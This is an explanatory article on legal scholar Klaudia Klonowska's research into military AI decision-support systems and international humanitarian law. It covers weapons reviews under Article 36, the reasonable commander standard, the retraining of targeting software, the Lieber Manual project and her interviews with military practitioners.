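# Klaudia Klonowska: her career and research on military AI and international law

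## Career, collaborators and the field she works in

Klaudia Klonowska is a legal scholar who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to choose targets, and what international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, requires of the people who rely on AI. She is a postdoctoral researcher at Sciences Po Paris, where she coordinates the Digital Justice Clinic. The Asser Institute's profile *Klaudia Klonowska* also lists her as an associate fellow of that institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, and as a member of the International Law Association's Committee on AI and Technology Law. The profile's heading still reads "PhD researcher", but she defended her thesis at the University of Amsterdam on 18 March 2026. She is also managing director of a manual on AI and the law of war, which an international group of lawyers is writing under the leadership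 of the US Military Academy at West Point.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the targeting rules

Suppose a drone films a road near a front line. Software trained on labelled images identifies a vehicle as a military truck and shows it to an officer as a possible target. The officer then approves or refuses the strike. The software is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and advises a human, who makes the decision. Klonowska's thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), describes real systems that monitor threats, classify objects, develop targets and recommend courses of action, using data that range from satellite images to social media activity. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2026), she said that predicting individuals' behaviour and affiliations from social media and intercepted conversations is more problematic than recognising objects.

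If someone launches a munition to search the same road, and it finds and strikes a matching vehicle without an officer's approval, it is an autonomous weapon system. Once activated, such a system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Definitions differ in some details. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems in a Military Context* (Rademaker, Arkhipov-Goyal and colleagues, 2021), a Dutch report that Klonowska co-wrote, adds the condition that no human can stop the attack after launch to its definition of lethal autonomous weapons. That definition excludes a munition with a working abort button, even if it picks its own target.

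The distinction between the two systems depends on what the officer does. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that AI strongly influences its operators, and that it is hard to adjust their trust so that they step in exactly when the system fails. An officer who approves nearly everything the software flags still formally makes the decision, but catches few of the software's errors.

The same three targeting rules bind the attacker in both cases. Under the rule of distinction, the officer may attack the vehicle only if it is a military objective. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, that status depends on the object's nature, location, purpose or use. A pickup can therefore be a lawful target when it is carrying ammunition to the front, but not when it is carrying vegetables, so a label based on the vehicle's shape gives the officer only part of the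 information needed to decide whether it is a military objective.

The rule of precautions obliges the officer to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the identification against a second source, waiting until the vehicle has left the village, or calling off the strike if a bus pulls up alongside. How much the rule requires depends on what counts as feasible. Klonowska worried in the interview that forces working at the speed AI makes possible have no time in practice for additional precautions, and so make fewer of the checks the law expects.

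Proportionality can rule out an attack even when the target is certainly a military truck. If the truck is beside a clinic, the officer must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. The treaty gives no number for "excessive". According to Klonowska, statistical errors in software can lead to misidentified targets and more civilian deaths, but software can also help commanders take more into account by analysing an attack's indirect consequences.

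### Early posts and the Hague Centre publications

Klonowska took a bachelor's degree in liberal arts at Amsterdam University College and a master's in international law and technology at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. As Poland's Youth Delegate to the United Nations, she spoke at the 73rd General Assembly in New York. According to the biography in her thesis, she contributed at Amnesty International to the wording of the due diligence principle in EU Regulation 2021/821, which controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The principle concerns what exporters of surveillance technology must check before they sell. She also coordinated two initiatives of the Global Counterterrorism Forum, an intergovernmental body. One was on maritime security, and the other was on how states put terrorist suspects on watchlists. According to an older Asser Institute profile, the watchlist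 initiative resulted in a published Watchlisting Toolkit.

She began writing about military technology at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank where she was a junior strategic analyst. She co-authored three publications on military robotics there: a policy paper on governing autonomous weapons, a study of cooperation between armed forces and industry, and the January 2021 capstone report that collected the papers from a two-year project.

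Of these, the policy paper is the most important for her later work. *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs, 2020) responded to a stalemate in diplomatic talks organised around the phrase "meaningful human control". States read the phrase differently, and the leading military powers did not want to give up a possible advantage. Klonowska and her co-authors therefore collected other proposals from the literature, including accountability frameworks, a total ban, compensation under tort law, legal personhood for machines, and various technical devices. One such device, an "ethical governor", was a separate algorithm that would check whether an attack met the requirements of humanitarian law and then whether it complied with operational orders. If the attack failed either check, the algorithm would keep the weapon from locking on. They recognised the difficulty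 that someone would first have to turn legal principles into code.

They then sorted the proposals by stage of a weapon's life (production, proliferation, deployment and use) and found an apparent gap at proliferation. In December 2019 they presented the results to about twenty legal, military, political and technical experts. Chavannes and colleagues argued for working with existing law, which already applies to autonomous weapons. They said states should clarify how it applies and get more states to comply. They particularly emphasised the duty to review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which only a few states had formalised.

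Their ten recommendations, five domestic and five international, include codes of conduct for private contractors, continuous testing of whether a system's settings suit the environment where it is used, and better technical knowledge among policymakers. They also wanted willing states to form a coalition to promote technical standards and share the cost of checking the technology.

The list does not include a ban. The authors judged that improving existing regimes was the most feasible route, and much of their argument depends on feasibility. The study was funded under a framework agreement with the Dutch ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, which were also among its intended readers. The view that existing regulation suffices came from a single expert session. The authors' judgement about what states would accept in 2020 is reasonable, but it does not prove that the rules cover every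 hard case, and they wrote that the rules need clarification for specific technologies.

In their study of cooperation, Klonowska, Bianca Torossian and Frank Bekkers argue that the development, integration and use of a military robot do not follow one another in a line. Klonowska returns to this point in her thesis. According to the HCSS summary, repeated testing sends the system back for refinement, so developer and end user have to keep working together. Her later term "techno-legal tinkering" describes a similar loop in military AI, the continual modifying and retraining of a system, which she argues also shapes what people think the law allows.

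### DILEMA, the supervisors and the co-authors

Klonowska wrote her thesis at Asser and the University of Amsterdam as a member of the DILEMA project team (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence). The team studied how engineers and armed forces can build legal and ethical requirements into military AI at the design stage, instead of leaving lawyers to judge the finished product. The Dutch Research Council funded the project through its programme for responsible innovation. Bérénice Boutin, a legal scholar at Asser, led it, and Klonowska credits her with identifying decision-support systems as a gap in the research. The team also had three postdoctoral researchers, including Sadjad Soltanzadeh. According to the programme for the project's 2023 conference (Asser Institute, 2023), Boutin chaired a panel on subjects such as weapons reviews for language models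 and liability for military AI, and Klonowska chaired one on human-machine interaction in military decisions.

Marten Zwanenburg and Thilo Marauhn supervised the thesis, with Boutin as co-supervisor. In her acknowledgements, Klonowska thanks Zwanenburg for supporting her even when the research went in "non-doctrinal directions" for a while. Doctrinal research, the usual work of academic lawyers, means establishing what the law is from treaties, judgments and state practice. Klonowska did this, but she also interviewed military practitioners in the United States and the Netherlands and drew on science and technology studies, which looks at how people build and use technology.

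Her co-authors come from both sides of that divide. She published an article with Tasniem Anwar in 2025 on how law and technology together produce terrorist suspects, a subject close to her earlier watchlisting work. The same year, she and Sofie van der Maarel wrote a post urging lawyers to pay attention to "deep sensing", a newer military label for AI-assisted surveillance. Two book chapters from 2026 are closer to mainstream military law. One, written with Taylor Woodcock, who shared her office during the doctorate, examines the limits of comparing humans with AI in legal debate. The other, written with Jonathan Kwik, covers AI in present conflicts and the future of military law. In the last months of the doctorate she worked most with Michael Schmitt, a professor at the University of Reading who also sat on her thesis committee. In the acknowledgements, Klonowska jokingly thanks him for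 "doctrinal (re)disciplining".

Sean Watts, a law professor at West Point, arranged a research stay for her there from March to May 2024. She conducted some of her interviews during the stay and says she took questions to the office of Hitoshi Nasu, another law professor, almost daily. Articles of War, the blog of West Point's Lieber Institute for Law and Warfare, has published four of her posts.

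### The Manual

The Lieber Institute also hosts the manual project, which Schmitt and Watts direct, with Klonowska as managing director. Drafting began on 15 January 2025, according to the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, and the directors first presented the project officially at a United Nations conference in Geneva that March. The manual was then called the West Point Manual and has since taken the institute's name. The drafters include Kwik and Scott Sullivan, a West Point law professor who is the manual's primary technology adviser, according to Lawfare's profile *Scott Sullivan*. Partner institutions include the US Naval War College, the Netherlands Defence Academy, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and the National University of Singapore. Several have held workshops to inform parts of the text, such as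 those on maritime law, cyber operations and state responsibility.

The manual is intended for commanders and their legal advisers. It is modelled on the Tallinn Manual, in which experts set out how existing law applies to cyber operations. Watts helped to draft both volumes of the Tallinn Manual (Texas Tech University, 2025). Such a manual does not bind states, but it has influence if military lawyers find it useful and governments do not object too strongly. Partly for this reason, the directors plan to consult states.

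Watts described the method at a workshop in Singapore in April 2026, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *AI Manual Workshop* (2026). Subject specialists contribute, editors review, and a "red team" challenges the draft before outside experts and states see it. The project aims to capture the range of reasonable legal views without promoting a single one. It began with lethal autonomous weapons and has since widened to other military AI, including decision-support tools, which are Klonowska's subject.

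The manual's drafters say they will clarify existing law rather than create new law, and not everyone in Singapore thought that would be enough. Zhixiong Huang argued for a new binding treaty because existing law does not, in Huang's view, adequately address accountability gaps or liability when AI causes unlawful harm. Pisal Chanty disagreed in the case of decision-support systems, arguing that the three targeting rules and Article 36 already provide a sufficient legal basis and that the problems are opaque models, biased data and shortened decision times. The manual's premise is close to Chanty's view and to what Klonowska and her co-authors had recommended in The Hague six years earlier.

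Her thesis fits the project less well. Klonowska concluded that doctrinal analysis alone cannot show how AI changes decisions and legal norms in practice, whereas the workshop reaffirmed an orthodox approach based on the sources of law recognised in the Statute of the International Court of Justice. The manual's directors partly address that objection by bringing in engineers, companies and serving officers. Nobody outside the project can tell yet whether what those people report will change the legal text or only illustrate it.

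The manual is still unpublished. The Lieber Institute expects the work to run into 2027, while *AI Law and Governance*, from its Singapore partner, the NUS Centre for International Law, gives 2028 as the year of publication. Workshops continued through the spring of 2026, and Klonowska presented the project in Bonn in March and in Tallinn in May. The *Asia-Pacific Journal of International Humanitarian Law* has since published a special issue with papers from the Singapore meeting, and New York University's Reiss Center on Law and Security has joined as a partner.

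## Her legal arguments on reviewing and judging military AI

### Software that fires nothing

Klonowska's first legal argument about decision-support systems concerned Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, in some or all circumstances, breach the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. Lawyers and governments usually call this the "weapons review". Klonowska thinks the nickname has misled them because it leaves out "means or method".

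Klonowska posted a paper on the subject in April 2021, according to the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021). It appeared as *Article 36* (2022), a chapter in the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law*. In January 2022 she published a shorter version on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The Protocol defines none of the three terms. According to Klonowska, the drafters left them open on purpose so that states could not escape the duty by inventing or relabelling their tools. Lawyers long took "means" to be the design of a weapon and "methods" to be the way it is used. In 2003 Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces, instead defined a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". A mine-clearing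 vehicle fits this definition.

The second Tallinn Manual says that states should review cyber means of warfare, and many have begun to do so. Because malicious code often causes harm through a chain of effects, Klonowska infers that Article 36 already covers tools that cause harm indirectly.

Her case is weakest where it moves from malicious code to decision support. Unlike malicious code, which does damage once someone releases it, a list of suspected targets does none until an officer orders a strike. She also accepts that the review doesn't cover cyber espionage, because it is passive collection of information, and a sceptic could put software for sorting intelligence in the same category. She answers that such software interprets and filters information before anyone sees it. Target-recognition software, for example, identifies a vehicle that a video feed would only show.

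Not every military program needs a review on her reading. In the chapter she sets four criteria, and a system must meet all of them:

- it poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law
- it is integral to military decision-making
- it has a significant impact on military operations
- it contributes to critical offensive capabilities

In the blog post, she replaces the last two criteria with whether the system provides "actionable" information and whether the military intends to use it in the conduct of hostilities. The blog version looks easier to apply, since a reviewer can see what a program produces but may not know its impact until someone has used it in a war. Both versions start with a slightly circular criterion, because deciding whether a system poses a challenge to the law requires part of the legal analysis that the review is for.

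The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, according to Russell Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) quotes a 1979 US Army definition that limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure or damage. If an army bought software that combines satellite images with radar tracks to rank the places from which an enemy may be launching rockets, an artillery officer could work down the list and order strikes. Under that definition, lawyers would examine the gun and the shell but not the software.

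The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor needs examination when it is a critical part of a missile system. By the same reasoning, the ranking software might need a review if the manufacturer built it into the launcher, but not if it ran on a laptop in an intelligence cell. The two governments said in 2017 that what else counts as "means" was open to debate.

Under Klonowska's criteria, software that ranks possible launch sites needs a review wherever it runs. It poses a challenge to the rule of distinction because it might rank a farmer's trailer of irrigation pipes as a launcher. The officer also uses it to choose targets, its ranking determines which sites get attention, and the army bought it to direct fire. The reviewer would want to know how often it mistakes civilian structures for launch sites and on what terrain the developer tested it, and could then forbid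 its use in towns or require a second source for every site. A program that schedules fuel deliveries would not need a review, however much the army depended on fuel.

Buchan reaches nearly the same conclusion with a simpler argument. He classes Lavender and Gospel, two systems that Israel has used in Gaza, as means of warfare because they help operators identify enemy forces and structures, even though people make the final decisions. He needs no theory of indirect harm, because finding targets directly affects offensive capability and McClelland's definition applies unchanged. This seems the stronger argument. Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate. He also notes that Klonowska implied that decision-support systems are "means" but ultimately relied on the claim that they are at least "methods", so lawyers who agree on the outcome still disagree on the category.

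State practice is a bigger obstacle than anything in the legal reasoning. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, yet fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, though both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. Israel calls reviews the best instrument for ensuring lawful means of warfare but does not call them a duty. Buchan offers a fallback in the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which obliges states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. He thinks this requires some review before a new system reaches the battlefield, though a narrower one than Article 36 requires. Klonowska may well have the better reading of the treaty, but it does not bind two of the states whose software matters most. Governments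 also tend to keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a given program had one.

### When an update makes a system new

Article 36 applies to "new" systems, and AI developers keep changing theirs. Klonowska discusses this in "Elusive Adaptability in Military AI", an article on feedback loops and legal reviews that she lists in her thesis as forthcoming in *Computer Law & Security Review*. It deals with offline learning systems, which do not learn while in use. Developers train the model, fix its parameters and then release it. This should make legal review easier, because lawyers examine the same model that soldiers will operate.

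A feedback loop removes much of that advantage. Developers use data from the battlefield to train another version and send it out, so the model changes between operations even though it never learns during one. In her thesis, Klonowska describes software engineers who adjust AI systems at the front when performance fluctuates, which is part of what she means by techno-legal tinkering.

The launch-site software shows how a loop could go wrong. If officers strike only the sites at the top of the list, the army learns what was at those sites but little about the others. Developers who retrain the model on the results may strengthen the patterns it already favoured, while the launchers it overlooked never enter the data. Each monthly update might be small, but after a year the model could behave quite differently from the one the lawyers approved.

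Buchan would require another review only after a "material" change, and he rejects the view of some states and scholars that AI systems need continuous review. For example, he would require a new review if a military modified software that defends its own networks so that it pursued attackers into theirs, but not if engineers made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Retraining is harder to classify, because the system's purpose stays the same while its errors change. He quotes British policy, which prescribes further review after any change in use or capability. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

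Buchan's point is practical, since no legal office can repeat its review for every software patch. But the materiality test only works if somebody measures each patch's effects. An army could run every version on the same set of test images and consult its lawyers when the errors change by more than a margin agreed at the first review. Without a routine like this, the developers decide which changes are material, and they may not realize that this is a legal question.

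### Who decides what is reasonable

Even a thorough review assesses a system in general, so a commander still has to judge each strike. In the third chapter of her thesis, Klonowska examines the United Nations talks, the international summits on responsible military AI and a related political declaration, and finds no binding treaty that explicitly governs decision-support systems. Their lawfulness depends on existing targeting rules, which contain open-ended words such as "feasible" and "excessive". She concludes that AI's effect on compliance varies with the context. Her fourth chapter is about the standard lawyers use to interpret these open-ended words.

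Under the reasonable commander standard, lawyers ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the same attack decision. The Geneva Conventions do not contain this standard, but Klonowska explains in *Designing for Reasonableness* (2024), a post for the Lieber Institute's blog, that international courts have come to use it as the limit of a commander's discretion. The standard allows for honest error, so a commander who hits the wrong building does not necessarily break the law if the decision was reasonable given the information reasonably available.

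Lawyers have mostly treated reasonableness as a quality of the commander's thinking. A 2000 report for the international tribunal on the former Yugoslavia mentioned differences in commanders' doctrinal background, combat experience and national military history. Scholars have since disagreed about whose judgment should be the standard. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen hold that assessing an attack requires solid operational experience. Janina Dill replies that weighing military gain against human life draws on basic moral commitments, which civilians also have, rather than on technical military skill.

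Klonowska thinks both sides overlook what happens before the commander starts weighing the evidence. Computer-vision software may go through thousands of photographs and show analysts only the few in which it recognises a military missile vehicle. The commander can judge those few carefully but cannot consider a photograph the software passed over, such as one showing the same vehicle delivering water an hour earlier. Sensors also leave gaps because satellites pass at intervals, drones come down to recharge and heavy rain spoils voice recordings. She therefore treats reasonableness as the product of an arrangement that includes the software, the rules of engagement, the institution's goals and the commander's own judgement.

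Klonowska argues that even with a human in the loop, an analyst who cannot trace why the software flagged a site, and who has no other source, may be unable to verify it. A steady stream of suggestions also creates pressure to act before the target moves. Investigators have trouble judging the decision afterwards because they need the information available at the time, which now includes everything the algorithm had access to when it made its selection.

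Taylor Woodcock, who wrote her thesis in the same project, draws an uncomfortable conclusion from this in the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026). AI predictions normally have margins of error, and a commander cannot foresee which prediction will be wrong. The errors can therefore come to count as reasonable, and the software can systematically repeat the same harm without anyone breaking the law. But this does not always follow. A commander who knows that a system often mistakes trailers for launchers can foresee that kind of mistake, even without knowing when it will happen, and a court could ask whether it was reasonable to strike without checking. Klonowska's later idea of reasonable reliance shifts attention to the commander's decision to strike without checking.

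A section of Klonowska's fourth chapter is titled "The Impossibility of Programming Objective Reasonableness". She concludes that attempts to program this standard into software produce outputs that are neither objective nor reasonable, because developers build subjective choices into a system when they select its data and design its model.

To train a model to tell reasonable attacks from unreasonable ones, engineers need past or invented cases that somebody has already labelled. Officers and the public might label the same strike differently, so choosing the labellers means taking a side in a legal dispute. Blank, Corn and Jensen would presumably prefer the officers' labels, while Dill would not let the officers settle the matter. Engineers could survey the public, but Klonowska thinks the "common" sense that such surveys are supposed to reveal is an illusion.

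Other choices look purely technical. A developer who finds a photograph of a truck under a tarpaulin can label it "launcher", label it "civilian" or discard it. If the model has no category for "unclear", it will sort every covered truck into one of its existing categories. The Protocol has no rule for these choices, and the officer who later sees a red box around a truck will not know that the developer made one. Klonowska concludes that AI does not remove the law's ambiguity, and that it shifts authority over what counts as reasonable towards the people who design and program the systems.

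She therefore suggests that software offering several courses of action may encourage officers to question them, while software offering only one probably discourages it. This is plausible, but she doesn't test it in the post, and a hurried officer might take the first option listed. Drawing on an interview with her, Cakmak (2025) reports in *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare are not matched* that she has also pressed legal scholars to engage with developers.

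Tobias Vestner, who heads the security and law programme at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and is a reserve legal adviser in the Swiss armed forces, starts from the same facts but expects a better outcome. AI systems need precise parameters, so people who want to use them must turn the law's qualitative judgements into quantities. Vestner (2024) argues in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that this work will make the law itself more objective. He applies the argument to all three targeting rules, including the parts that have resisted definition, such as when civilian harm is excessive and how much doubt rules out an attack. He also acknowledges technical problems, including unpredictable systems and excessive trust in their recommendations.

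Klonowska and Vestner agree that AI changes the law's meaning in practice, but they disagree about the word "objective". Vestner is right in the sense that if an army writes down a number for acceptable civilian harm, its officers will decide more consistently and critics will have something definite to challenge. Klonowska's argument about hidden choices does not refute this, since commanders also make subjective choices and seldom record them. But the number still comes from somebody's judgement, and officers can apply it consistently even if it is wrong. The benefit to the law also depends on publication. If the parameters stay classified, as legal reviews usually do, other states and courts cannot use them to settle what "excessive" means.

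A more practical objection to Klonowska, which doesn't depend on any claim about objectivity, is that AI can improve compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). Peter Margulies makes this point in the subtitle of a 2018 paper that she cites, "Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance IHL Compliance". If software notices a school that a tired analyst would have missed, the children are safer, whoever chose the training data. Klonowska can accept this, and her third chapter allows that AI may improve some assessments. Her argument about programming reasonableness shows that developers share in the commander's judgement, but not that the shared judgement is worse than the commander's alone.

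### Better than whom?

Klonowska and Woodcock argue in a book chapter, summarised in the Asser Institute's *[New publication] Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), that comparing military AI with humans wrongly treats the two as alternatives, when using AI produces complicated interactions between them and changes how targeting works. They told Stories of Purpose The Hague, in *AI in the battlefield*, that "even a well-performing AI-enabled system" can therefore have unintended consequences. The comparison is made by supporters of military AI, who say that its greater speed, accuracy and certainty will improve compliance with humanitarian law. States use the same claim to justify large investments.

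They are also suspicious of accuracy scores. Woodcock told the University of Amsterdam that accuracy rates come from a test environment and that a model can get a high one for a bad reason. She gave the example of a system that was very successful at telling wolves from dogs but turned out to be relying on the snow in the background.

Even a correctly measured accuracy rate can mislead. Suppose the launch-site software classifies 95 per cent of sites correctly and a human analyst 90 per cent. The software scans 10,000 sites, of which 100 hide launchers. It finds 95 of the launchers but also flags 495 harmless sites, so about five in six of its suggestions are wrong. The analyst has time for only 200 sites, two of them with launchers, and flags about 20 harmless ones. The software is more accurate, yet it gives the officer roughly 25 times as many harmless sites. It also finds launchers that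 the analyst never gets to, and those launchers may be firing at a town. Whether the army attacks the harmless sites depends on what the staff do next, which the accuracy rate does not measure.

Klonowska and Woodcock want lawyers to examine all the interactions between people and machines. For the launch-site software, that would mean asking how long an officer has for each site, what other sources the officer can consult, and whether anyone sees the images that the software discarded. These questions concern distinction and precautions more directly than asking whether the software is more accurate than a person. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, criticizes the same comparison between humans and machines in the debate on autonomous weapons.

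Heller expects machines eventually to fight more humanely than soldiers. Klonowska and Woodcock's criticism does not refute his point that an army that gives up a system will use something else, which may kill more civilians. The comparison also matters legally, because the rule of precautions covers the choice of means and methods of attack. If two are available and one would feasibly spare more civilians, the commander has a legal reason to choose it. Their criticism is strongest against comparisons of a model with a person, and much weaker against comparisons of a staff with the software and a staff without it. An army could compare two such staffs by giving them the same recorded operation, then counting the civilian sites that each approved for attack and the checks that each made first.

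## What she found by interviewing military practitioners

Klonowska interviewed officers and engineers to learn how they use decision-support systems. She lists 16 interviews in her thesis, conducted between January 2022 and August 2024. Eight participants are named, and the other eight are anonymous "military practitioners", four Dutch and four American. The named participants include Commander Michael Brasseur, who led the US Navy's Task Force 59, and Lieutenant Colonel Ton van Heusden, the Dutch envoy to that unit. She also spoke to the head of data science and AI at NATO's communications agency, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, and the two officers who ran West Point's law department. She made field observations alongside the interviews.

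Interviews like these can show how people work with a system, what frustrates them and what they do when it fails, but not how often it fails. All the participants came from Dutch, American or NATO institutions, so the interviews are weak evidence about practice in the Israeli, Ukrainian or Russian forces. Brasseur was describing a unit under his own command, which gave him inside knowledge and a reason to present it favorably. AI has improved a great deal since August 2024, so some complaints about its performance may be out of date.

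The full text of Klonowska's thesis is under embargo until 18 March 2028. For now, the public can read only its summary, table of contents, interview list and bibliography, along with her articles and interviews she has given. These give her conclusions but little of the testimony, so outsiders cannot yet check how many participants reported a given problem or whether Dutch and American officers disagreed.

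### How tinkering works

Klonowska concludes from her interviews that bringing AI into military practice is slow and difficult, although supporters promise that it will make decisions better and faster. She also concludes that it requires good data, specialised training and an ability to cope with new kinds of uncertainty. Much of the effort goes into techno-legal tinkering with systems already in use.

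The problem starts with a mismatch between the training data and the battlefield. Developers may train a model on clear photographs of trucks and aircraft, but in war, rain and smoke obscure objects and the enemy changes how things look. Klonowska cites a 2023 CNN report that Russia was covering aircraft with car tyres, possibly to protect them from Ukrainian drones. A model trained only on images of bare wings might miss these aircraft.

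The model's performance therefore rises and falls, and its users may be slow to notice because it can take a long time to find out what a strike hit. When they do notice, engineers adjust the system by retraining the model on new pictures, rewriting code or changing what appears on the screen. Some work alongside the troops as "forward-deployed" engineers, a job title at the American software company Palantir.

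The adjusted system then needs to be tested again, but Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that updated systems usually cannot be tested adequately, and that a small change to the code can have big consequences. Retraining a model to recognise aircraft covered with tyres might make it more likely to mistake a scrapyard for an airfield. Engineers could rerun the old test images, but those show the battlefield as it used to be, and collecting new ones takes time. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, assessing a model's reliability may be difficult or even impossible if nobody can explain how it gets from input to output. In a 2025 interview with the Asser Institute, Klonowska also described a "cascading effect", in which one algorithm's mistake passes into the systems connected to it.

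Finally, people get used to the uncertainty that remains. They expect the next update to fix each fault, and the prospect of steady improvement distracts them from the faults that persist. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam, "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it."

In her view, tinkering changes the limits of lawful conduct by changing what commanders normally do, which partly shapes lawyers' idea of a reasonable commander. If officers routinely attack based on identifications that nobody has checked since the last update, the practice begins to look normal, and an officer who follows it looks reasonable. This can happen without any state changing a treaty or the engineers speaking to a lawyer. Interviews are good evidence that officers' own sense of what is reasonable is shifting, but weaker evidence that the law has shifted, since a court could still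 find a common practice unreasonable.

### Lists of suspects

*The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) gives a more detailed example in Skynet, a secret programme that the US National Security Agency used to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The paper draws on leaked slides, court papers and earlier research rather than Klonowska's interviews.

Analysts started with the phone records of known couriers and trained an algorithm to find other people with similar habits. Suspicious habits included travelling frequently, switching the phone off often and using it only for text messages and calls of zero duration. The analysts kept changing the algorithm until the people at the top of its list matched their expectations, then concluded that their approach was working. This check is close to circular, because they had adjusted the algorithm to produce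 the match.

Anwar and Klonowska argue that vague law made the method easier to use. American policy allowed lethal action against a person whose full name was unknown, as long as officials had used all reasonably available resources to identify the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that members of an armed group with a "continuous combat function" can be targets, but does not give clear criteria for recognising who has one. A pattern in phone data could fill that gap. They use the term "co-production" to describe how the technology's patterns and the law's vagueness together determine who counts as a terrorist suspect.

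Their other case is a French watchlist of people suspected of Islamist radicalisation, which had more than 20,000 names at its peak in 2018. Relatives, teachers and employers can report people, and intelligence services add data from surveillance. The exact criteria are secret, but those mentioned in public statements include growing a beard, sleeping on the floor and resenting dogs. Since 2019 the authorities have also compared the list daily with records of psychiatric patients. When a name and date of birth match, a hospital official carries out a "removal of doubt" procedure, which checks that both entries refer to the same person but doesn't assess whether that person is dangerous. France's data protection authority objected that hardly any rules governed this step, which could in theory take place over the phone.

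The public record doesn't establish how often, if ever, Skynet's output led to a strike. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist, sued the US government over his alleged inclusion on a kill list, which he linked to Skynet. The court called the inclusion conjectural and found no adequate link between the list and the programme. Anwar and Klonowska see the case as evidence of how hard it is to challenge a secret list.

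### Tinkering as ordinary engineering

Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that tinkering with military AI systems is necessary, but also problematic because it adds uncertainty. An engineer might say that nobody gets a model right the first time, and that a model nobody updates will get worse as the enemy adapts. West, Keene and colleagues write in the Australian Army's journal that the advantage in war goes to the side that adapts more quickly (*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability*).

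Her co-author Jonathan Kwik is more hopeful about managing that uncertainty. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2025), he proposes a cycle in which armed forces report accidents, analyse them and adapt, to make the same accident less likely to recur. One of Klonowska's interviewees, Jasper van der Waa of TNO, co-wrote a chapter in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) on a similar feedback loop from governance to operations.

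These proposals answer much of the criticism, as long as someone records each change, tests it and can withdraw it. But this takes time, so an army that tests every update gives up some of the speed that West and colleagues value. Innovation on the Ukrainian front is already so fast that it strains American policies on weapons reviews, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*.

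There is little evidence on whether this experimenting protects civilians. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives an encouraging example, the American LUCAS drone, which recognises objects by sight instead of flying to fixed coordinates. It is more precise than the Iranian drone it was copied from and does less harm to civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American military AI reduced harm in Somalia, where civilian harm increased after its introduction. Neither case is conclusive, because LUCAS was compared with a different weapon, which is weak evidence about the effect of updates, and civilian harm in Somalia could have risen for other reasons, such as more strikes or looser rules. To show that its updates improve a system, an army would need to compare that system's errors before and after each one.

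### The single pane of glass

Klonowska's first detailed case is Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that experimented with uncrewed vessels and AI in the Middle East. Its dashboards were meant to provide a "single pane of glass", an industry phrase for one screen that combines many streams of data. Commanders have long wanted such a screen, which they call a common operational picture, so that everyone on a staff sees the same ships in the same places.

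Klonowska found that many companies contribute to the single screen. In late 2022 the Navy ran Digital Horizon, a three-week exercise with 15 uncrewed systems. Her bibliography includes material on Saildrone's uncrewed vessels, Anduril's technology, BigBear.ai's Ursa Minor dashboard and an Accenture display for controlling several boats at once. Each company's product depends on data or software from others.

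If an uncrewed boat films a fishing vessel, one company's software may label the image, another's may compare the vessel's position with the identification signal that ships broadcast, and a third company's dashboard may show the result as a red dot. If the dot should have been green, an officer cannot tell from the screen whether the camera, the label, the signal or the dashboard was at fault. People who want to "open the black box" of military AI would have to examine several systems here, each with a different owner. The officer is even less likely to notice a vessel that the software filtered out. Klonowska concludes that dashboards influence what people think as well as what they see, because dashboards determine in advance what deserves attention.

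Older operational pictures were selective too, since somebody had to decide which reports to mark on a paper chart. But a commander could ask that person why a ship was missing, while a dashboard's user may have nobody on board to ask. The case does not establish how far a dashboard changes decisions to attack, because Task Force 59 was an experimental unit and only two participants, its commander and the Dutch envoy, are linked to it in the interview list.

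The US Army has similar ambitions on land, under the name "deep sensing". Klonowska and van der Maarel (2025) discuss two of its projects in *Deep Sensing, the New Military AI*. HADES equips high-altitude aircraft for surveillance beyond the front, and TITAN is a ground station that combines data from space, the air and the ground. Palantir leads the group of companies building TITAN. Both projects collect more data than people could analyse in time, so they need AI to pick out what matters and suggest targets. HADES staff have also spoken of developing "patterns of life", the kind of behavioural analysis that Skynet's analysts attempted with phone data.

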